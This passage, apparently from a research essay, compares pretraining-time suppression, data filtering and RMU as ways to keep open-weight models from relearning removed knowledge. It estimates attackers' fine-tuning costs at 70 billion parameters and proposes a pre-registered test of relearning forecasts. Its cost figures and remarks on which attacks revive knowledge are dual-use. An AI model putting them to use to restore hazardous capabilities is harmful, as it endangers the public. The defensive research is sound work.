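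Glarou and Jaggi also varied the suppression strength at the three smaller sizes. At first, increasing the strength made relearning much harder and only slightly reduced general performance. Beyond some point, resistance to relearning levelled off while general performance kept falling. Larger models reached a higher level of resistance and lost less general performance in doing so.

### Why gradient ascent works here and not afterwards

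Gradient ascent has worked poorly on models that have finished pretraining. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a "catastrophic collapse", in which the model quickly becomes useless. This happens because the gradient stays about as large as before even when the model already gives the correct token almost no probability, so training keeps changing the weights.

Gradient ascent applied after pretraining also gave almost no protection. Glarou and Jaggi ran it on the filtered model with 521 million parameters, using the same medical documents and a penalty for changing the model's predictions on other text. Relearning then took only 1.06 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 13.5 times for suppression during pretraining. General loss was about the same in both cases.

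Tests of start time, however, suggest that suppression does not have to start early. They follow a design from *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), which rewrote harmful training text and added refusals, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. In its 1.7-billion-parameter models, the best start time depended on how the model generated its answers. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the safest results with standard sampling, while starting at 0% was best with a search that discards continuations the model flags as unsafe.

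Glarou and Jaggi used the same start times and kept the number of suppression steps fixed, so a later start meant more frequent steps. They adjusted the strength to keep general loss about equal. The table gives the relearning cost as a multiple of the cost after filtering alone, with the increase in biology loss in brackets.

| Start of suppression | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million |
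|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of pretraining | 3.1 (1.01) | 4.1 (0.73) | 13.5 (0.70) |
| 20% | 3.0 (0.90) | 6.1 (0.72) | not reported |
| 60% | 3.7 (1.18) | 6.8 (0.96) | 16.0 (1.02) |

Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining gave the most resistance at every model size but did the most harm to biology. Glarou and Jaggi conclude that an early start becomes more attractive as models grow. The biology figures support this, since the advantage of starting immediately widens from 0.17 to 0.32. The resistance figures are less clear, because an immediate start kept 83% of the resistance of a late one in the smallest model, 60% in the middle one and 85% in the largest.

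They tentatively suggest that early in training, a model may not yet represent medicine separately from other subjects, so training against medical text damages features that everything else depends on. Larger models may develop this separation sooner.

The benefit of suppression during pretraining may come from alternating it with ordinary training. It probably doesn't come from starting early if starting 60% of the way through works better than starting immediately, and the same objective does almost nothing after pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi similarly suggest that suppression opposes medical predictions while pretraining keeps supporting useful predictions elsewhere. A developer might then get some of the benefit by resuming pretraining on a finished model and adding suppression steps, but Glarou and Jaggi did not try this.

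### Other objectives and shared records

Six alternatives to gradient ascent did worse in the smallest model. One stopped lowering a token's probability once it fell below that of a random guess. Others trained the model towards uncertain predictions, or towards the predictions of a weaker model. Imitating the model's own checkpoint from 5% of the way through pretraining raised the relearning cost to about 1.4 times that of filtering, while gradient ascent raised it to about 1.9 times at a similar general loss. In a separate test, suppressing only the medical words within each document did somewhat less damage to biology knowledge but made relearning easier.

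Suppression worked better with separate optimiser records than with a shared one. *DualOptim* (2025) had already used two optimisers for post-hoc unlearning, one for forgetting and one for retaining. Glarou and Jaggi compared separate and shared records in a model with 224 million parameters, trained with AdamW. With a shared record, medical loss before the attack was 25.2 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 8.1 with separate records, but nearly all of the extra loss vanished in the first few steps of the attack. Sharing the record made relearning easier, at 2.5 times the cost after filtering instead of 3.4 times, and raised the loss on biology papers by 54 instead of 2.

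A high starting loss is therefore a poor predictor of resistance to relearning, as it was for RMU. It also doesn't explain why resistance grows with model size. Before the attack, PubMed loss was 11.1 above parity at 521 million parameters and 8.0 above parity at 1.03 billion, yet the larger model took longer to recover.

Suppression also made relearning harder in a small model pretrained on the unfiltered corpus, but combining it with filtering made the model much more resistant for the same general loss. Glarou and Jaggi suspect that filtering matters more in larger models, which might have enough capacity to learn medicine from the ordinary training steps and still suppress it when tested. The model would then have the kind of hidden knowledge that makes post-hoc unlearning easy to undo.

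### Token filtering catches up

A longer attack provides the clearest challenge to the result. Glarou and Jaggi continued fine-tuning their two largest models up to 0.08% of the pretraining token count (8 million tokens for one and 16 million for the other). On medical questions, the suppressed models stayed worse than the document-filtered ones to the end, and the gap was wider at the larger size. They also started out worse than models pretrained with token removal, but that gap closed at both sizes, and sooner in the larger model.

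At 521 million parameters, the suppressed model needed nine times as many PubMed tokens as the token-filtered one to reach parity, but at that point their losses on medical answers were almost identical, at 2.32 and 2.34 above the unfiltered model's. Much of the extra fine-tuning seems to have undone the suppression rather than taught the model medicine. The fine-tuning also raised loss on general subjects from 0.28 to 0.71 above the unfiltered model's, so the attacker ended up with a less capable model overall.

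Token filtering may also compare better with suppression than these figures imply. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, needed about nine times as many tokens to undo token removal as to undo document filtering at 1.8 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi needed only about twice as many at 1.03 billion. The models, filters and test texts differ, but a token filter as resistant as Rathi and Radford's would cut suppression's lead over token filtering at the largest size from ninefold to about twofold. Suppression could also be added to token-filtered pretraining, but Glarou and Jaggi leave that combination to future work.

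The steep part of the trend also comes only from the runs with Muon, an optimiser that Rathi and Radford stopped using because it undertrained their models as they scaled up. With AdamW, at the two smallest sizes, the number of tokens needed to undo suppression rose from 530,000 to 640,000. The ratio of this number to the number needed after filtering rose from 1.9 to 3.4, mostly because the filtered model became easier to attack.

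Every suppressed model reached parity within 100 steps. Medicine was the only subject tested, and the attacker always trained on medical papers. Text from the retain domain, which revived knowledge in models treated with RMU and TAR, might work here too, because the suppressed models processed medical documents during training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that measured resistance depends on the form of the attack, and that even complete removal of the information does not guarantee slow relearning. The 2.09 million tokens are therefore an upper bound on what an attacker needs, and a different attack could change both that figure and how it grows with model size.

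## Can measurements on small models predict the cost for large ones?

Measurements on small models cannot yet predict the cost for large ones, at least for the safeguards that look most promising. Before releasing an open-weight model, a developer would like to know how much it would cost someone to restore its hazardous knowledge. Measuring this directly means training the large model and, for a parity comparison, a second one that has learned the hazardous material. Maiwald and colleagues price their attacks by assuming that an H100, a standard AI chip, costs $4 an hour and runs at 34% of its top speed. On those assumptions, one compute-optimal training run would cost about $1.9 million at 70 billion parameters and about $400 at 1 billion. Researchers would therefore rather use a ladder, a series of models built the same way at increasing sizes. They remove a harmless proxy domain from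 each model, measure the relearning cost, and extend the trend to sizes they have not trained.

### Extending the trend to 70 billion parameters

Glarou and Jaggi warn that their experiments do not establish that their trends continue in larger models or hold for hazardous knowledge. The extrapolation below is illustrative arithmetic on their token counts, not a forecast of theirs. It assumes that the tokens needed for parity, *D*, follow a power law in the number of parameters, *N*, and draws the line through their smallest and largest models:

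$$k=\frac{\ln(D_2/D_1)}{\ln(N_2/N_1)},\qquad D(70\text{ billion})=D_2\times 68^{k}$$

The factor of 68 is the step from their largest model, with 1.03 billion parameters, to one with 70 billion.

| | RMU | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent *k* | −0.06 | 0.76 |
| Tokens to parity at 70 billion parameters | 0.12 million | 52 million |
| Pretraining share | 0.000008% | 0.004% |
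| Operations | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| Time on one H100 | 2.5 minutes | 18 hours |
| Money | 16 cents | about $70 |

Undoing suppression would cost an attacker more than 400 times as much as undoing RMU, but still only about $70. With these exponents, the cost of undoing suppression grows as *N*<sup>1.76</sup>, so it would reach $10,000, the threshold in the forum post discussed earlier, at about 1.2 trillion parameters.

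The figure of $70 also depends heavily on which of the four models one uses.

| Models used to fit the suppression trend | *k* | Tokens at 70 billion | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest and largest | 0.76 | 52 million | $70 |
| All four | 0.85 | 80 million | $110 |
| Three smaller ones | 0.94 | 136 million | $190 |
| Two largest | 0.41 | 12 million | $16 |

The fit to the three smaller models predicts 2.6 million tokens for the largest model, which has 1.03 billion parameters. Glarou and Jaggi measured 2.09 million, so the prediction is 25% too high, even though that model is only twice the size of the next largest. They weakened the suppression in the largest model, which may explain part of the error.

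A standard 95% prediction interval around the four-model fit runs from 1.6 million to 3.9 billion tokens at 70 billion parameters, or about $2 to $5,500. Even that interval may be too narrow. In a simulation modelled on real training runs, *Conformalized Scaling Laws* found that standard 95% intervals covered the results at larger, held-out scales only 61% of the time.

The RMU forecast is much less sensitive to measurement error. The measured costs could easily be off by half a step of the attack, or about 20,000 tokens. If both end points are off by that much, in the directions that change the forecast most, the predicted cost at 70 billion parameters still falls between about 9 and 30 cents. For it to reach $1,000, *k* would have to be about 2. A developer can therefore rely more on a forecast that a safeguard will stay cheap to undo than on a forecast that it will become expensive, because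 only the second depends on estimating a steep slope correctly.

### What could bend the line

The largest model in the ladder is nine times the size of the smallest, and the extrapolation is to a model 68 times larger still. In compute-optimal training, that 68-fold increase in size requires 4,600 times as much computation, or 3.7 orders of magnitude more. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested similar forecasts by predicting how often Pythia-12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, solves a problem within a given number of attempts. The forecasts were reliable only when they included models within about two orders of magnitude of Pythia-12B's training computation. If the same held for relearning, a forecast for a model with 70 billion parameters would need a ladder that reaches at least 7 billion.

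Predictions also depend on the type of curve fitted. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) fitted curves to five small Pythia models and used them to predict the loss of the three largest on a test of predicting words in passages. A plain power law, the kind used above, was off by 22% on average. Adding a constant, for the loss that no amount of training removes, cut the error to 6%. On a version of the family trained on data without duplicates, the constant reduced the error less, from 22% to 10%. Four measurements of relearning cost are too few to settle whether the curve needs such a constant.

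Single runs add noise that nobody can estimate from the published results. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model once, and Roland and colleagues did the same at 2 billion parameters and above. At 5 billion, the GRAM model was unexpectedly good at virology with its virology module switched on. Roland and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between model size and the training settings, and drew a dotted line to where they think the point should have been. An anomaly in the largest model distorts an extrapolation the most, because that model has the most influence on the slope. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found that published scaling laws are hard to reproduce and that those based on small models are unreliable.

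Small models may also learn different things than large ones do. Roland and colleagues suspect that when a small untreated model improves in a specialist domain, most of the gain comes from general features of language, which a filtered model can learn from other text. In larger models, they suspect, more of the gain comes from the domain itself. Measurements taken only on small models could therefore miss the part of relearning that matters most in large ones.

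Parity also requires more knowledge as models grow. An attacker only needs a useful model, and a large filtered model may be useful before anyone attacks it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford found that document filtering left their largest model with about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. If the factor were still 30 at 70 billion parameters, the filtered model would have about as much medical knowledge as an unfiltered one with 13 billion. The cost of reaching parity could therefore keep rising with size while the cost of reaching any fixed level of knowledge fell to zero. The factor grew with size in their experiment, which would delay the fall to zero, but a forecast of the cost of parity alone would not show that fall.

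One could forecast a fixed score on WMDP instead, but the smallest models score no better than chance, so they provide no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) partly solves the same problem in mathematics. Its method makes a test easier by degrees, for instance by showing the model a worked solution with some words blanked out. Models that score almost nothing without help then get some questions right, and accuracy rises smoothly with both the amount of help and model size. A single curve fitted to both can be used to predict how a much larger model will score without help. Across several model families and three tests, this reduced the median error from 21 percentage points to 4.3.

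A hint puts knowledge into the prompt, so hinted scores might show how well a model uses the prompt rather than what it has relearned. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the relevant text came with the question. Loss on the correct answer, which Glarou and Jaggi also measure, avoids the floor without adding information.

The models that people download differ from those in the ladder in two further ways. Developers often train them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one trained briefly. The protein models suggest that longer training changes the result, since the effect of filtering was still growing when pretraining stopped. Many large models are also mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Marin, an open training project, is building one with 535 billion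 parameters, of which about 23 billion are active at a time. Nobody has shown whether the suppression formula should use the active or the total parameter count for such a model. The active count gives 22 million tokens for parity, and the total gives 240 million.

### Do medicine and viral proteins stand in well for hazardous knowledge?

Medicine is a practical proxy for hazardous knowledge because it is common in educational web pages. Glarou and Jaggi's figures for their filter imply that roughly a tenth of their corpus was medical. Ordinary web pages contain less biomedical text, and even Rathi and Radford's models with 1.8 billion parameters, which were trained on such pages, did badly on medical tests.

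Hazardous knowledge is probably much rarer in training text, and rarity could raise or lower the relearning cost. An untreated model that has seen a subject only a few times knows less about it, so an attacker has less to restore to reach parity. But rare facts also seem easier to unlearn than common ones, as *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* found, so less may remain for an attacker to revive, which would raise the cost. Roland and colleagues come closer to realistic proportions, with each of their four domains making up about 0.25% of the training text, but their attack uses a fixed budget and so does not measure the cost of reaching parity.

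Filters may also work less well on hazardous text than on medical text. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random and found that when the labels were good to begin with, even a few more errors made filtering much less effective. They could also use language models far more capable than the ones they were training to help label the text. A developer training a frontier model has no far more capable model to use, and hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, which makes it hard to label.

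The trend with model size can differ even between two harmless subjects. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) used prompts, without fine-tuning, to recover knowledge from unlearned models of several sizes. Larger models revealed less about Harry Potter, with correlations between size and recovery of −0.92 and −0.96 under two unlearning methods. For facts about politicians, the correlation under one of those methods was only −0.12. Prompting is a different attack from fine-tuning and the number of models was small, but the result suggests that a slope measured in one domain may not apply to another.

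Viral proteins are closer to the real concern than medicine is, because some come from dangerous viruses. But Maiwald and colleagues stress that their tests measure what a model can predict about viral proteins, and that no benchmark yet links this to biological risk. The protein models are also trained on strings of amino acids, so their exponents are weak evidence of how a chatbot would relearn from scientific prose.

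Practical skill is the hardest part to represent. Making a weapon takes laboratory technique and judgement that papers convey poorly, so a model at parity on text may help an attacker less than its score suggests. Working procedures may also take more fine-tuning to teach than isolated facts. Rathi and Radford note that their filter targets text related to a subject, which isn't quite the same as text that teaches a model to apply it. Experiments on medicine can show which safeguard is stronger and perhaps why, but there is no established way to convert a token count for medical papers into one for weapons knowledge.

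### Computing is only part of the price

The $70 estimate covers one successful run by an attacker who already has the text and knows what to do with it. A fuller account would be

$$\text{total cost}=R\cdot\frac{6ND}{v}\cdot p+C_{\text{data}}+C_{\text{skill}}$$

where *R* is the number of runs, *v* the operations a chip performs per hour, *p* its hourly price, and the last two terms are the costs of obtaining the text and the expertise. Twenty runs to find good settings would bring the computing to $1,400.

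The 52 million tokens of text, about as much as 500 novels, could cost far more than the computing. Medical papers in that quantity are free. Maiwald and colleagues left out the cost of finding their protein sequences because most are public, but they noted that this may not apply to other kinds of data. If an attacker had to pay an expert $100 an hour to find and check suitable text, at 50,000 tokens an hour (both figures are invented), the text would cost about $100,000, well over a thousand times as much as the computing for one run. Li and colleagues spent about $55 per question on WMDP, which gives some sense of what expert checking costs.

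An attacker could reduce that cost by training on the same text repeatedly. Ten passes would cut the hypothetical figure to about $10,000 if the model learned as much from repeated text as from new text. Glarou and Jaggi's attack makes a single pass, so their results do not show how few distinct papers would be enough.

The protein experiments give some support to controlling access to data. When Maiwald and colleagues left certain viral families out of pretraining, a model with 650 million parameters got worse at those families and hardly changed on the others, so it had needed data from a family to learn that family. But withholding data only slows an attacker down. Fine-tuning the team's largest filtered model only on data the filter had allowed closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations.

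The expertise needed does not scale with model size the way computing does, either. Fine-tuning all the weights of a large model is harder to organise than fine-tuning a small one. A standard optimiser needs about four times the memory of the weights alone, which for 70 billion parameters at two bytes each comes to 560 gigabytes, or seven H100s before counting anything else. Attacks that train a small set of added weights avoid much of this. More importantly, once a skilled person has restored the knowledge and shared the new weights, everyone else can download them instead of repeating the work.

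### Forecasts that held up on larger models

Researchers in other areas have tested extrapolations over similar distances, and some were very accurate. The Marin project trained a series of language models of increasing size, called Delphi, and registered a forecast for the largest, which has 25 billion parameters, before the result was known. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computation than the run. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models, then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much computation. The law's largest error in predicting their losses was 0.66%.

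Accuracy is harder to forecast than loss, but van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the largest Delphi model's score on school mathematics problems to within 3 percentage points. They used only models from the Delphi ladder trained with at most a thousandth of that model's computation. The actual score was 25.9%, and a standard fit to the same smaller models gave a prediction 13 points too low. The researchers already knew the score, so this was a test on held-out data and not a forecast made in advance.

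Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, did commit to a forecast in advance, for the loss in Marin's run with 535 billion parameters. They froze it in August 2026, based on four smaller models and the first 3.84% of the large run. Over the next 14 measurements, their average error was 0.022, compared with 0.058 for the project's own scaling law. Without the early results from the large run, their error would have been 0.079. The measurements stop at less than 15% of the run, so the forecast of the final loss remains untested. The improvement from early results suggests that a developer could try attacking saved copies of a large model while it is still training, and use the results to correct a relearning forecast before the run ends.

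No one appears to have published a comparable test for the cost of relearning, and accurate predictions of loss don't guarantee accurate predictions of that cost. Pretraining loss is averaged over a lot of text, whereas relearning cost depends on when one model's loss crosses another's under the best known attack. Small errors in predicted loss therefore become larger errors in predicted cost. For a model with a loss of 3.0, a 1% error is 0.03, a seventh of the gap that Glarou and Jaggi's attacker had to close after document filtering.

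### A safe way to test a relearning forecast

A convincing test would use only harmless knowledge and keep the largest model out of the fit:

1. Choose several proxy domains that differ in how common they are and in whether they consist mainly of facts or of procedures. Medicine, a rare programming language and watch repair would do.
2. Pretrain more than one model at each size with the same recipe, and include sizes up to at least a tenth of the held-out model's.
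3. Before anyone attacks the held-out model, publish the fitted curve, a prediction interval and the result that would count as failure. Include the simplest rival forecast, that every size needs the same number of tokens.
4. Tune the safeguard and the attack separately at every size, with the same number of attempts for each. Then let a second team attack the held-out model by any method it likes.
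5. Report distinct texts, tokens, steps, pretraining share, operations and money, both for parity and for a fixed level of knowledge, and include the runs that failed.

The lower end of the interval matters most because a developer who overestimates the relearning cost releases a model that is easier to attack than expected, and cannot take it back. Underestimating the cost may lead the developer to hold back a model unnecessarily.

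*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models retain during pretraining, shows how to register predictions in advance. Its researchers recorded every prediction and threshold in version control, which logs each change to a file, before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read them. They released the registration document with the paper and listed each prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. In one group of five, two failed. The researchers also trained some models and have left them unevaluated for a later replication.

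Much of the expensive work needed to test post-hoc methods such as RMU is already done. The Delphi ladder has publicly downloadable models from 447 million to 25 billion parameters, with three separately trained versions at every training budget except the largest. Researchers could apply RMU at each size, use the untreated originals as the standard for parity, and forecast the result for the largest model from the smaller ones. Filtering and suppression would need new pretraining, which would cost about $330,000 per model at the largest size, using the rates above.

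Even proxy experiments call for some discretion. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code because the results could help someone undo a real safeguard. A developer or government laboratory with suitable security could test whether the proxies predict anything about hazardous knowledge by running the same attack on one hazardous domain at a few model sizes. It could then publish only how far off the proxy-based forecast was.
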